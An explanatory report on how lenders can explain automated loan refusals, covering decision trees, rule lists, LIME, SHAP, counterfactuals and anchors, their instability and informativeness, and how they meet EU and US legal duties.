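A lender that uses a shallow decision tree could explain a refusal like this: "We refused your loan because your income is €2,000 a month, and we refuse all applications with an income under €2,500. A higher income alone would not have been enough, because we also refuse applicants who have missed a payment in the past 24 months and use more than 50% of their credit limit. You have missed two payments and use 70%. We would have approved the loan if you had earned at least €2,500 and had either missed no payments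 in that period or used no more than 50% of your limit. We did not consider how long you have lived at your address. If any of these facts is wrong, please tell us and we will check your application again."

Under the US principal-reasons rule, income is the safe reason to list. The lender also tested for missed payments, but naming them as a principal reason would be hard to defend because they had no effect on the result. The lender never tested this applicant's credit use, so that belongs among the conditions for approval, not the reasons. A French public body would also have to describe the operations it carried out, including the missed-payments test, and say that this test did not change the result.

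Austria's data protection authority required KSV1870 to show how important each input was. A tree has no coefficients to show this, but the lender can explain that income alone was enough to decide the case, that missed payments and credit use would have been enough together, and that residence played no part. This explanation also discloses the tree's entire rule, which matters to a lender that regards the rule as a trade secret.

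### How common redundant tests are

Izza and colleagues trained trees on dozens of public datasets with two programs. One, Interpretable AI, is designed to produce readable trees, and they limited it to six levels of tests. The other, ITI, produced deeper trees on average. In the first program's trees, 32.1% of paths on average contained at least one redundant feature, and in the second's 46.9% did. The 2020 paper by Izza and colleagues includes two credit datasets:

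| Dataset and program | Levels of tests | Paths | Paths with redundancy | Average share of features redundant on those paths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German credit, Interpretable AI | 6 | 13 | 38% | 29% |
| German credit, ITI | 10 | 50 | 46% | 22% |
| Lending, Interpretable AI | 6 | 23 | 73% | 25% |
| Lending, ITI | 14 | 254 | 69% | 25% |

These are percentages of paths rather than of applicants, and a redundant path may handle many applicants or almost none. But well-built trees clearly have this problem too. Izza and colleagues found redundancy in all 24 example trees they list from textbooks and research papers. In several published trees that an algorithm had made as small and accurate as possible, 55% to 75% of paths were redundant. They also prove that some rules cannot be written as a decision tree without redundancy.

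"On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees" concludes that decision trees should not be considered interpretable if interpretable means that the explanations are short. Its evidence is a good argument against sending applicants every condition on the path, but a weaker argument against using a tree, because the paper's method removed the redundant conditions from a whole tree in 0.06 seconds on average for the Interpretable AI trees. The shorter explanation is still exactly true of the model that made the decision.

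### The order of the tests proves little

The lender could redraw its tree with income first. Anyone under €2,500 is refused, and the tests for missed payments and credit use follow for everyone else. The new tree makes the same decision about every possible applicant with three tests instead of four, and our applicant's path shrinks to "income under €2,500, refusal". But redrawing does not remove every redundant test. On the path to approval for someone with a missed payment and low credit use, the missed payment still makes no difference.

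*Leveraging Predictive Equivalence in Decision Trees* (McTavish, Boner and colleagues, 2025) studies trees that make the same predictions but arrange their tests differently. Training algorithms choose among these trees more or less arbitrarily, so the first test is not necessarily the most important reason for an applicant's result. Standard importance scores don't solve this problem, because they also depend on the arrangement. In one of the paper's examples, a result requires two conditions, and two equivalent trees test them in opposite orders. One condition scores twice as high as the other in the first tree and half as high in the second.

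Their remedy is to rewrite the tree as a minimal list of sufficient conditions, which is the same however someone draws the tree. For this lender the list of refusals has two entries:

- income under €2,500;
- a missed payment and more than 50% of the limit in use.

The list also helps when a fact is missing or in dispute. If our applicant says that both missed payments are errors, the lender can reply immediately that the refusal stands either way, even though they disagree about the answer to the first test in the original tree. McTavish and colleagues deleted half of the values at random from four datasets. Small trees in this form could still give a definite result for 2.4 to 3.9 times as many cases as trees read by following the path.

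### What depth does

A tree with K levels of yes-or-no tests has at most 2^K endpoints, which is 8 for three levels and 64 for six. The lender's tree has three levels but only five endpoints. In the experiments by Izza and colleagues, the six-level tree for German credit had 13 endpoints, while a six-level tree for recognising letters had all 64.

As a tree grows, each path stays fairly short, but the rest of the explanation gets longer. If half of a tree's 64 endpoints are approvals, the lender has to compare a rejected applicant with 32 paths and may find far too many sets of changes that would lead to approval to list in a letter. Deeper trees also tend to have more redundant tests. In one tree with 48 levels, Izza and colleagues found a path 40 tests long for which five or six features were enough to guarantee the decision.

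Trees of the same size can differ in how easy they are to follow. Bertsimas and colleagues compare two trees for telling iris species apart, each with three tests, two levels and two errors. The first test in one tree sorts most of the flowers correctly on its own, while the first test in the other sorts them badly and makes sense only after the reader has seen the rest of the tree. Putting income first in the lender's tree has a similar advantage, because the first test then settles every low-income case.

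### A retrained tree may give a different reason

Lenders retrain their models as new loan records arrive, and a small change in the records can produce a very different tree. A training program typically picks the test that best separates past defaulters from other borrowers, divides the records by that test, and repeats the process in each group. If the best two tests perform almost equally well, a few new records can change which one the program picks. The program then divides the records differently, so every test further down may change too.

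Bertsimas and Digalakis (2023), in *Improving Stability in Decision Tree Models*, attribute the problem to the many differently built trees that predict about equally well. McTavish and colleagues counted such trees for records of 6,907 people used to predict rearrest. On average, 12,785 trees with at most three levels came close to the best score for accuracy and size. Many were the same rule with its tests in a different order or had pointless final tests, but 2,135 distinct rules remained.

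A change of rule matters to the applicant even if the result stays the same. Suppose retraining replaces this tree with the one from the beginning, which refused our applicant for having two missed payments and using more than 60% of the limit. That tree still refuses the loan, but income is no longer a reason, so an applicant who had found a better-paid job in response to the first notice would be no closer to approval.

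A larger training sample makes a tree's predictions more reliable, but not necessarily the reasons for them. *Boosted decision trees* (2022) notes that different trees perform equally well when the sample is large enough, but can vary a great deal when it is small. *Decomposing Observational Multiplicity in Decision Trees* (2026) proves that the part of the variation caused by the tree's structure disappears if that structure stabilizes as the sample grows. A lender cannot count on that stability when its borrowers or the economy are changing.

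A lender can also choose a tree for its stability. Bertsimas and Digalakis measure the distance between two trees by matching their paths, ignoring differences in order, and use this distance to pick the most stable tree from a collection. Across six medical applications, stability improved by 38% on average and predictive power fell by 4.6%. Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on how much the extra errors cost the lender.

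Linear models may have an advantage here, because retraining can adjust a coefficient slightly without changing the rest of the formula. In *Quantifying structural stability of transparent models for general insurance pricing*, Côté and Côté (2026) retrained several kinds of model on three car insurance datasets. Generalised linear models, a family that includes logistic regression, were stable when the numerical inputs were measured from their averages. Near-duplicate inputs remain a problem, however. The comparison did not include single decision trees, which Côté and Côté consider too simple for insurance data.

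A lender needs to keep every version of its model, whatever the type, and record the dates each was in use. The Court of Justice requires an account of the procedure actually applied, and an explanation based on the current tree may be wrong for a refusal made last spring.

### Why €2,500?

An applicant who earns €2,450 can understand the income test and still ask why the limit is €2,500. The tree does not contain the answer. As Bertsimas and Digalakis describe it, training searches for the division of the records that gives the fewest errors, sometimes with a penalty for complexity. The lender can truthfully say that this limit produced the fewest errors on its past loans, but that is a weak justification for using it.

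The lender's records may not even determine the exact income limit. Suppose none of its past borrowers earned between €2,400 and €2,600. Every limit in that range produces the same errors on the past loans, and many training programs choose the midpoint, €2,500. The lender then refuses the applicant who earns €2,450, although it has never lent to anyone in that range.

To defend the €2,500 limit, the lender needs evidence from outside the tree. It could compare default rates just above and just below the limit, or try limits of €2,400 and €2,600 and count how many decisions and defaults would change. It could also have a reason unrelated to past defaults, such as a household budget showing that people on lower incomes could not afford the repayments. The lender should record its justification when it adopts the tree, since one written after a complaint will be less convincing.

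The default rate at an endpoint needs similar care because it may be based on few borrowers. If only 20 past borrowers had a missed payment and an income under €2,500, and six of them defaulted, the rate is 30%, but one more default would have made it 35%. *Decomposing Observational Multiplicity in Decision Trees* treats this uncertainty within an endpoint separately from instability in the tree's structure. Even if the structure is stable, the lender may know very little about the risk of people like the applicant.

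### Rule lists

A rule list is a series of if-then rules in a fixed order, and the first rule that fits a case decides it. The lender's policy fits into four:

1. If income is under €2,500, refuse.
2. Otherwise, if there is no missed payment, approve.
3. Otherwise, if more than 50% of the limit is in use, refuse.
4. Otherwise, approve.

In *Interpretable Machine Learning*, Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021) group decision trees with rule lists and decision sets (unordered collections of rules). They recommend all three for fairly clean tabular data, especially when it has categorical variables that interact in complicated ways. A rule list can be much shorter than a tree that expresses the same policy.

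Our applicant's refusal is easy to explain because rule 1 decides it. Later rules are harder to quote on their own because "otherwise" means they apply only when the earlier rules don't. Rule 3 mentions only credit use, but it applies only to people with a missed payment, and a notice that left this out would be wrong about everyone with a clean record. If rule 20 in a longer list decides a case, the lender has to check which of the 19 earlier rules the explanation depends on. Redundancy may also remain, since Izza and colleagues expect results for rule lists to be similar to those for trees.

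Finding the nearest changes is also harder with a rule list than with a tree. Each approving path in a tree contains every condition an applicant must meet. In a rule list, the applicant must satisfy an approving rule and avoid every refusing rule above it, and there may be several ways to avoid each one. *Explaining Decisions in ML Models* (2025) shows that this search is efficient for trees but intractable in general for rule lists and decision sets. A loan officer can search four rules by hand, but a lender with a long list should test whether it can find the changes before using the list to refuse people.

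## How opaque models are explained after the fact, and when those explanations fail

A lender that uses a neural network or a large ensemble needs a second method to find the reasons for a decision, whereas it could read them directly from a scorecard or a shallow tree. The second method typically runs the model on altered versions of the applicant's data and compares the results.

These methods are easier to judge on a model whose behaviour the reader already knows. Suppose a lender uses an opaque model to give each applicant a risk score, and refuses anyone who scores 1.0 or more. The model gives 2.0 to anyone who has missed a payment *and* uses more than half of their credit limit. It gives 0 to everyone else, including those who meet only one condition. Our applicant has missed two payments and uses 70% of the limit, so the score is 2.0. The lender has to explain the refusal without knowing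 this rule.

### LIME fits a small formula around one applicant

The short linear formula that LIME fits around one applicant is called a local surrogate. The method has four steps:

1. Create altered copies of the applicant, often thousands, by changing some of the facts at random.
2. Run the opaque model on every copy.
3. Give more weight to the copies that resemble the applicant most.
4. Fit a linear formula to the weighted results, and report its largest coefficients as the reasons.

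In the example, the copies fall into four groups, depending on whether they keep the missed payments and the high credit use. Only copies that keep both score 2.0. If the four groups have equal weight, the best-fitting linear formula starts at −0.5 and adds 1.0 for each fact a copy keeps. If each changed fact cuts a copy's weight to a quarter, the formula starts at −1.28 and adds 1.6 for each fact kept.

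| Facts the copy keeps | Opaque model | Formula with equal weights | Formula that favours close copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.92 |
| One | 0 | 0.5 | 0.32 |
| Neither | 0 | −0.5 | −1.28 |

Both formulas include the right facts. But a lender that read the coefficients as effects would tell the applicant that a clean payment record lowers the score by 1.0 or 1.6, depending on the formula, when it actually lowers the score by 2.0. The second formula is more accurate for the applicant but much less accurate for people to whom neither fact applies.

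The ICO's *Annexe 3* describes this as a seemingly unavoidable trade-off between making a surrogate simple enough to understand and making it complex enough to represent the original. The ICO suggests measuring the fit with R², the share of the variation in the model's results that the surrogate reproduces. Here R² is 0.67 for the first formula and 0.89 for the second. But R² is an average over all the copies, so a high value does not guarantee that the formula is right about the applicant.

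### SHAP divides the score among the facts

SHAP applies the Shapley method to every input of a model. Its baseline is usually a whole population, called the background.

1. Choose the background population.
2. For each possible group of facts, keep the applicant's values for that group, fill in the other facts from people in the background, and average the model's scores.
3. Add the applicant's facts one at a time, in every possible order, and note how much each one changes the average.
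4. Average each fact's changes over all the orders.

Suppose that 30% of the background population have a missed payment, 40% use more than half of their credit limit, and the two facts are independent. The average score is then 2.0 × 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.24. If everyone had a missed payment, as the applicant does, the average would be 2.0 × 0.4 = 0.8. If instead everyone used more than half of their limit, as the applicant does, it would be 2.0 × 0.3 = 0.6.

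Missed payments therefore add 0.56 when they come first (0.8 − 0.24) and 1.4 when they come second (2.0 − 0.6), an average of 0.98. The same steps give 0.78 for credit use. These two values and the population's average of 0.24 add up to the applicant's score of 2.0.

Now suppose that 40% of the background have a missed payment and only 20% use more than half of their limit.

| Background population | Missed payments | Credit use | First reason |
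|---|---|---|---|
| 30% with missed payments, 40% over half the limit | 0.98 | 0.78 | Missed payments |
| 40% with missed payments, 20% over half the limit | 0.72 | 1.12 | Credit use |

Only the background population has changed. If *p* is the share of people with missed payments and *q* the share with high credit use, the values for these two facts are (1 − *p*)(1 + *q*) and (1 − *q*)(1 + *p*), respectively. The first is larger whenever *p* is smaller than *q*, so the rarer fact always ranks first. If the first population were all applicants and the second were people who had narrowly passed, a US lender could put either fact first, because the commentary on Regulation B allows comparison with either group.

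Removing the missed payments removes the whole 2.0, and so does bringing credit use down to half the limit. This is true in any population and is the most useful fact for the applicant, but neither row shows it.

Linear models also need a baseline, and changing it can reorder their reasons in the same way. But their coefficients stay fixed, so if a lender deletes a wrongly recorded missed payment, only the contribution of missed payments changes, and by the same amount against every baseline. In the SHAP example, clearing the missed payments lowers their value by 1.4 in the first population and 1.2 in the second. It also lowers the value for credit use by 0.6 and 0.8 respectively, although the applicant's credit use has not changed.

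### Searching for a different result

A counterfactual search looks for a version of the applicant whom the model would approve.

1. Decide which facts may change, and how to measure the size of a change.
2. Alter the applicant's facts and run the model on the result.
3. Keep the versions that the model approves, and look for smaller changes that also work.
4. Report the smallest change found, or several different ones.

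The result of a search for the smallest change that would get an applicant approved depends on how the lender compares changes in different factors. For example, an applicant with two missed payments and 70% credit use could be approved with either no missed payments or 50% credit use. If the lender treats one missed payment as equal to 5 percentage points of credit use, clearing both payments is a change of 10 points and reducing credit use is a change of 20, so the search returns the clean record. If one missed payment equals 15 points, clearing both is a change of 30, and the search returns the lower credit use.

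Anchors, a related method, instead search for a rule that keeps the result the same. A rule's precision is the share of people it covers who get the same result as the applicant. In the first population, the rule "has a missed payment" has a precision of 40%, because 40% of people with a missed payment also use more than half of their limit. The rule "has a missed payment and uses more than half of the limit" has a precision of 100%. A perfect anchor, with a precision of 100%, amounts to a sufficient reason.

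### Which legal duties these methods could help meet

If the output is faithful to the model, each method could help with different duties.

| Output | What it could supply | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| LIME's largest coefficients | Principal reasons under US credit law; main elements under Article 86 of the AI Act | How the facts combined |
| SHAP values | The same, plus the importance and direction of each input, as Austria's data protection authority required of KSV1870 | Which effects belong to several facts together |
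| An anchor | Main elements, and a condition that led to the refusal | What the applicant could change |
| Counterfactuals | The effect of different data, as the EU Court of Justice suggested for credit profiling | A principle behind the listed changes |

The legal grounds for a public decision, the system's role and the risk of error must come from elsewhere, as they do with a scorecard or a tree. All four outputs also fall short of the combination level. The model never performed the sum 0.24 + 0.98 + 0.78 = 2.0, although it looks like scorecard arithmetic. A lender that presented it as the model's own calculation would have trouble meeting the Court's requirement to explain the procedure "actually applied".

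### What an applicant learns from one explanation

An explanation can describe a decision correctly and still be uninformative. For example, a refused applicant learns almost nothing about the model from "We refused you because your score was 2.0".

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, turned this idea into a mathematical test. The November 2026 version of their paper starts from a class *F* of models that the applicant considers possible, such as all decision trees with at most three levels. The real model is *f*, and *x*₀ is the applicant. They compare two sets:

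- *F*predict contains every model in *F* that gives the applicant the same result as *f*.
- *F*explain contains every model in *F* that gives the same result and for which the same explanation is also valid.

Suppose *n* other people are chosen at random, and we list every pattern of results that the models in each set could give them. The explanation is **informative** if there is some chance that *F*explain allows fewer patterns than *F*predict. It is uninformative if, with probability 1, both sets allow the same patterns, because the explanation then rules out no way the model might treat those people.

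An explanation can rule out a few models and still fail the test. A gradient explanation shows how fast the score changes as each input changes slightly. A tree's score is flat except at its cut-offs, so its gradient is zero for nearly everyone. An applicant who learns that their gradient is zero can rule out trees with a cut-off at exactly their own figures. But for each tree ruled out, another with a slightly different cut-off gives everyone on the list the same result as that tree.

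The main theorems apply this test to four methods:

| Explanation | Uninformative for | Informative for |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | All differentiable functions; all polynomials | Functions with a bounded gradient that cannot change abruptly; polynomials of limited degree with limited coefficients |
| SHAP | Trees of any depth; sums of separate trees for each input, if those trees can have any depth | Trees with a known maximum depth |
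| Anchor with precision below 100% | Trees of any depth | Trees with a known maximum depth |
| Perfect anchor | | Trees of any depth |
| Weak counterfactual: a change that works, but may not be the smallest | Trees of any depth; all continuous or differentiable functions | Trees with a known maximum depth; functions with a known limit on how fast they change, if the lender also reports the new score |
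| Strong counterfactual: the smallest change that works | | Trees of any depth; all continuous or differentiable functions |

The proofs of the negative results all use a model, from a sufficiently flexible class, that fits the explanation on a tiny part of the input space and can behave in any way elsewhere. For gradients, a little flexibility is enough. A linear function is fully determined by its gradient and one result. But if the function can also have wiggles, even ones too small to change any result noticeably, it can have almost any gradient at the applicant's exact position, and that gradient cannot be used to infer anything about other people.

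The SHAP result is more surprising because SHAP uses scores from across the whole population. But an applicant's SHAP values depend only on the average score and the scores of hypothetical people who share at least one exact figure with the applicant. A deep tree can isolate each person on the list in a tiny region where nobody shares an exact figure with the applicant. It can then assign those people any results and still produce the required SHAP values.

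This holds even for a model that adds up a separate function of each input. Günther and colleagues note that SHAP recovers each function's contribution exactly, measured relative to that function's average. But if the functions can be arbitrarily jagged, someone who knows what an income of €2,000 contributes cannot infer what an income of €2,100 would contribute.

Collecting more explanations does not help either. The negative results hold for any finite number of applicants, as long as the anchors do not overlap.

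### Why limited depth helps

A tree with three levels has at most eight endpoints, so it can give at most eight different scores. Suppose our applicant knows that the lender uses such a tree. The applicant knows from being refused that one endpoint leads to refusal, but as far as they can tell, the other seven might too, each with a different score.

The lender then adds a counterfactual, saying it would have approved the applicant if their credit use had been 50%. At least one of the tree's endpoints must therefore approve, which leaves only six for further refusals. This rules out the possibility that the tree refuses all seven people at seven different scores.

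Günther and colleagues conclude that explanations become informative only when the lender also tells the applicant how complex the model can be. This does little to favour post-hoc methods, because a lender with a three-level tree could send the decision path instead.

The exceptions work because they describe a region instead of a point. A perfect anchor guarantees the same result for essentially everyone it covers, and a strong counterfactual guarantees that nobody closer to the applicant than the counterfactual gets a different result. If credit use of 50% is the nearest change that would alter the decision, the applicant knows that every smaller change would still have led to a refusal. Ordinary search programs cannot guarantee this, because they stop at a reasonably close change, which may not be the closest.

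### What the theorems do not show about a trained model

The theorems concern classes of models, so they do not show that SHAP is wrong about a particular lender's neural network, or that the network behaves erratically near a particular applicant. The network may be very smooth there. The applicant cannot tell from the explanation whether it is, but the lender can investigate by running the network on similar cases.

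An "uninformative" explanation can still be useful to the applicant. A weak counterfactual fails the test because it gives the model's result at only one point, which a random list of people will almost never include. But that point is the one that matters to an applicant whose missed payments were recorded by mistake. "With no missed payments you would have been approved" shows that the mistake changed the decision, regardless of how the model treats everyone else.

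The test has a yes-or-no answer, so an explanation can pass it without being useful. For example, an ensemble of 300 trees with six levels each could, in principle, be written as one tree with at most 1,800 levels. For someone who knows only that limit, SHAP values count as informative because they would exclude some patterns among up to 2^1,800 endpoints, even though this helps no one. Günther and colleagues leave *how much* information an explanation carries to future work and describe their test as necessary but not sufficient for a useful explanation.

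The theorems about trees assume data spread continuously over the input space, where two people almost never share an exact figure. Missed payments come in whole numbers, and many people have exactly two, so the SHAP theorem does not directly cover a model built on such counts. The paper also shows that SHAP is informative for functions that are constant on the cells of a fixed grid, if the data cover the whole grid. SHAP stops being informative for a two-input version of these functions, centred on an average of zero, when the two inputs are always equal. It then relies partly on scores for people who could not exist, such as someone with 70% on one measure of credit use and 20% on its duplicate.

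A lender may report SHAP values or a counterfactual as facts about one case, but it should not let the applicant infer from them how the model treats similar cases unless it has tested the model on some of those cases.

### How much the lender can choose

*Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) contrasts engineers debugging their own model, who want the most revealing explanation, with a lender that has refused a loan and may prefer an explanation the applicant cannot contest. In this adversarial situation, the lender controls the explanation method, its settings, the exact shape of the model and the reference population, all of which affect the explanation.

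An explanation can depend on the choice of method, counterfactual and reference population. Four methods were used to explain the same prediction by the same ensemble of trees on public census records with 12 inputs. One version of SHAP gave great weight to the first input, while a method based on counterfactuals ranked the ninth input highest. On public German credit records with 20 inputs, an opaque model had more than 100 different counterfactuals for each person. In an artificial example with two population groups, changing the reference population from one group to both moved almost all of the importance from one input to the other.

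For a typical person in the German credit data, fewer than half of the counterfactuals that worked for a tree ensemble also worked for a logistic regression that gave the same decision. On diabetes records, a linear regression and a random forest agreed on 94% of predictions, but their SHAP values could be quite different even where they agreed.

These last two results are weaker evidence against post-hoc methods than the others, because two models that calculate differently should have different explanations. The same would be true of two different scorecards. But the results do show why a lender has to test a counterfactual on the model that made the decision, not on a convenient substitute. In a more worrying example, the researchers trained one classifier to 96% accuracy on breast cancer data and another of the same type on random labels. The SHAP explanations of the two were hard to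 tell apart, so a sensible-looking explanation is poor evidence of a sensible model.

All of this can happen without bad faith, but a provider can also manipulate post-hoc explanations deliberately.

Bordt and colleagues conclude that no unique true reason exists inside a complicated black box, and that an examiner who can query the model should ignore the provider's explanations and test the model directly. That is good advice for a regulator looking for discrimination, but it is less useful to a refused applicant, who usually cannot query the model and has a legal right to an answer from the lender. Some statements about a decision also hold even when there is no unique ranking of reasons. In the example, missed payments and credit use can swap places in the ranking, but changing either one still reverses the refusal.

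### When the methods disagree

For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists at US technology and financial companies. Twenty-two almost always used several explanation methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. Most were concerned when the methods differed on the leading inputs, their order or their direction, but not when only the numbers differed, since LIME and SHAP use different scales. One had seen two explanations of a loan refusal, one showing that a bankruptcy made refusal more likely and the other that it made refusal less likely.

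The researchers then compared six methods (LIME, a version of SHAP and four based on gradients) on a seven-input dataset of criminal defendants, the German credit data, news articles and photographs. For a neural network trained on the defendants' records, 10 of the 15 possible pairs of methods ranked the inputs in roughly opposite orders for some defendants. Disagreement was generally stronger on the credit data, possibly because its 20 inputs can be ordered in many more ways than seven.

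The methods' explanations also differed for logistic regression, though usually no more than for the neural network, and often less. The lender can ignore these differences for logistic regression and use the coefficients, but it has nothing similar to consult for a network. On photographs, however, LIME and SHAP ranked regions of the image almost identically, with a correlation of 0.90.

Practitioners had no settled way to resolve conflicts between explanations. In a separate survey of 25 people, 14 said they met such conflicts in their daily work. Of those 14, seven relied on personal rules, such as a favourite method, and five described no way to decide. The paper's headline figure of 86% combines these two groups, so it represents only 12 people. In about a third of cases, participants said they chose one conflicting explanation over another because it better matched their intuition,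 which is a bad way to choose the explanation for a refusal letter.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes letting developers control, during training, how much explanation methods disagree about a model. If developers have trained a model so that the methods agree, that agreement is no longer independent evidence that the explanation is right.

Tests of faithfulness can also conflict, so they do not settle every dispute. Shanklin and colleagues prove that three common tests can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. Two of these tests are easy to try on our example. If we add a second rule, under which low income alone adds 1.5 to the score, our applicant now scores 3.5. One explanation names missed payments and another names low income.

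- The first test replaces the named fact with a favourable value. Without the missed payments the score falls by 2.0, and with a higher income it falls by 1.5, so missed payments are the better explanation.
- The second test keeps the named fact and makes all the others favourable. Missed payments alone give a score of 0, and low income alone gives 1.5, so low income is the better explanation.

Each test gives the right answer for a different claim. The first measures what a correction would change, and the second measures the effect of the fact by itself. Shanklin and colleagues argue that an evaluator therefore has to decide what the explanation means before testing whether it is faithful. The first test is more relevant for an applicant who wants to know which record to check for errors.

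### What an exact answer costs

The informativeness theorems have two exceptions, perfect anchors and strong counterfactuals. The lender could therefore insist on these, but they are hard to compute for the opaque models that require such explanations.

*Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) compares how much computation it takes to answer four questions exactly about models whose inputs and results are all yes or no. In the table, "efficient" means the computing time grows only moderately (polynomially) with the size of the model. The other entries name classes of hard problems, for which no efficient general method exists under standard assumptions.

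| Question about one decision | Decision tree | Linear model | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the smallest number of facts whose change reverses it? | Efficient | Efficient | NP-complete |
| Do these facts guarantee it? | Efficient | Efficient | coNP-complete |
| What is the smallest set of facts that guarantees it? | NP-complete | Efficient | Σ₂ᵖ-complete, probably harder still |
| How many possible cases with these facts does the model accept? | Efficient | #P-complete | #P-complete |

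The first question corresponds to a strong counterfactual and the second to checking a perfect anchor. A lender can answer both efficiently for trees and linear models, but each type of model has other questions that are not easy to answer. For example, a lender can quickly remove redundant tests from a tree's decision path, but finding the *shortest* sufficient reason can be very hard.

*What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (Bassan, Amir and colleagues, 2025) extended the comparison to ensembles that vote on a yes-or-no result. The first three questions are as hard for ensembles of trees as for neural networks, even if every tree is tiny. But if an ensemble has only a few trees, several kinds of question can be answered efficiently. A lender that wants exact explanations should therefore reduce the number of trees before reducing their size. Combining just two linear models is enough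 to make the questions hard.

These results describe the worst case as models grow, and a particular model may be much easier to explain. With four yes-or-no facts, a lender can run any network on all 16 combinations. Twenty facts give about a million combinations, which is still manageable, but a hundred give about 10^30, which is too many to run.

The results also concern the final decision, not the score behind it. Many ensembles add up the scores of their trees, and the SHAP values of a sum are the sums of the SHAP values of its parts. Bassan and colleagues list SHAP as efficient to compute for a single tree when the inputs are independent, so it is also efficient for the score of such an ensemble. But these SHAP values don't show which changes would take the applicant across the cut-off.

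### Scoring the methods against the AI Act

There is no official ranking of explanation methods, but Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026) offer an unofficial one in *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*. They selected ten methods that appear in at least ten of 30 recent surveys and rated each from 1 to 5 on properties such as faithfulness, stability and brevity. They then weighted the ratings by what they took each article of the AI Act to require.

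They read Article 86 as requiring an explanation to name every input that influenced the result and no others, and to be stable and short. SHAP scored highest, at 0.80 out of 1, followed by Anchors at 0.68 and RuleSHAP, which uses SHAP to build a set of rules, at 0.67. Their formula and ratings also give 0.67 for DiCE, a counterfactual method, and only 0.40 for LIME, which received the lowest possible rating for stability.

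These numbers are judgements. ChatGPT produced the first estimates, and the researchers revised every one after reading the literature. The rankings stayed the same when they moderately changed the legal weights, but this does not test the ratings themselves. SHAP received full marks both for naming the right inputs and for missing none. If it had scored 3 out of 5 on each, its total would have fallen to 0.67, just below Anchors.

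SHAP's high stability rating also assumes a fixed model and input. But the first reason SHAP lists can change with the background population, so the rating is hard to accept unless the lender fixes that population too. Sovrano and colleagues say their scores do not prove compliance. The ranking is more useful as a warning about LIME than as a reason to trust SHAP.

### Checks before the explanation goes out

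Counterfactuals are the easiest to check because the lender can rerun each one on the exact version of the model that made the decision. It should then try a few nearby cases. If the model approves our applicant at 50% of the limit but refuses at 48%, the statement about 50% is true but would still mislead the applicant. If the model approves at every value tested from 50% down to 30%, the lender can report that range, which gives the applicant some of the information that a single counterfactual lacks.

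For SHAP, the lender should repeat the calculation with at least two defensible background populations, such as all applicants and people who just passed. If the first reason changes, the model may be combining facts, which the lender can test by changing inputs separately and together. In the original example, the score falls by 2.0 whether the applicant improves the payment record, credit use, or both. If the effects were separate, improving both would lower the score by 4.0. The lender should then give one reason, "missed payments combined with high credit use", instead of ranking the two separately. A model with 20 inputs has only 190 pairs to test, although testing pairs can miss effects that need three facts at once.

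Comparing methods helps find problems. If LIME and SHAP give different leading inputs, the lender should change each of those inputs and see how the model's output changes, rather than pick the explanation that sounds more plausible. It should also run LIME several times, because the random copies differ between runs. If the reasons differ too, the lender should use more copies or drop the method.

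Finally, somebody who reviews the refusal later must be able to reproduce the explanation. The lender should keep:

- the version of the model and the applicant's inputs;
- the explanation method and the version of its software;
- the background population and its date;
- the number of altered copies, the random seed and LIME's weighting of close copies;
- the measure of distance in a counterfactual search, and the facts that the search could change;
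- the results of the checks, including explanations that the lender calculated but did not send.

As with the baseline of a linear model, the lender should fix these settings in advance and use them for everyone.

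## Whether people can understand an explanation and contest the decision

The EU Court of Justice tied the right to an explanation to the ability to contest a decision, and US refusal notices have similar aims. According to Shanklin and colleagues, these notices should show applicants where they fell short, so that they can improve or correct an error, and should also discourage discrimination. The notices cannot discourage discrimination if a lender can name a harmless reason when the real one was a protected characteristic such as race. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) repeats Edwards and Veale's 2017 point that even an accurate account of which factors counted means little to someone who cannot use it to challenge the decision or correct the record.

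### Four questions for test readers

A lender can check whether a notice serves these aims by giving it to people who resemble its applicants and asking them four questions. The answers below are for the notice we wrote earlier from the logistic model, which estimated our applicant's risk of default at 47.5%.

| Question | Correct answer | Mistake to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Which facts about you did the lender use? | Two missed payments, 70% of the credit limit in use, €2,000 a month, one year at the address | Naming something the system never considered, such as savings |
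| Which fact counted most? | The missed payments, compared with the average applicant | Naming the fact that is easiest to change |
| What would have changed the result? | No missed payments, or one missed payment and 45% of the limit in use | Thinking that one missed payment fewer would have been enough |
| What could you dispute? | Any recorded fact that is wrong | Thinking that the decision is final |

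The notice is weakest on the last question because it invites the applicant to correct the four facts but doesn't mention human review or the chance to add information. Where the law gives the applicant these rights, the lender should add something like "You can ask a member of staff to review this decision and tell them anything our system did not consider."

Whether people can understand an explanation also depends on its wording. *The Feature Understandability Scale for Human-Centred Explainable AI* (2025) separates two things people need to know about an input: how it relates to the outcome, and how the organisation measures it. It cites earlier research in which users cared more about understanding the inputs than about how the model works internally. "70% of your credit limit" could refer to one card or all of them, and to the day of the application or a monthly average. An applicant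 who doesn't know which is meant cannot check the figure.

Asking readers whether they understood a notice is a poor test of whether they did. *Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias* (2026) tested 35 job seekers and 35 human resources employees on a dashboard for judging whether an algorithm is fair. Participants' sense of how well they understood the dashboard was only weakly related to how well they performed, and the human resources employees judged their own understanding no more accurately than the job seekers did.

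The laws discussed above set no pass mark for such a test, and a small test gives only a rough estimate of how many applicants understand the explanation. If 15 of 20 readers answer a question correctly, the share of all applicants who would do so could plausibly be anywhere from about 51% to 91%. A test of this size can still reveal a sentence that nearly everyone misreads.

### How well people follow a formula or a tree

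In *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019) asked 1,000 online participants to work out the results of three models by hand: a decision tree, a logistic regression, and a neural network with one hidden layer of three units. The models had two to five inputs with names like "a" and "b", so nobody could rely on knowledge of the subject. For the logistic regression and the network, a worksheet led participants through every multiplication and addition. Participants then had to work out what the model would do if one input changed.

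The table shows the share of correct answers among the 930 participants who passed a simple addition check and said they had tried their best.

| Task | Decision tree | Logistic regression | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work out the model's result | 77% | 64% | 60% |
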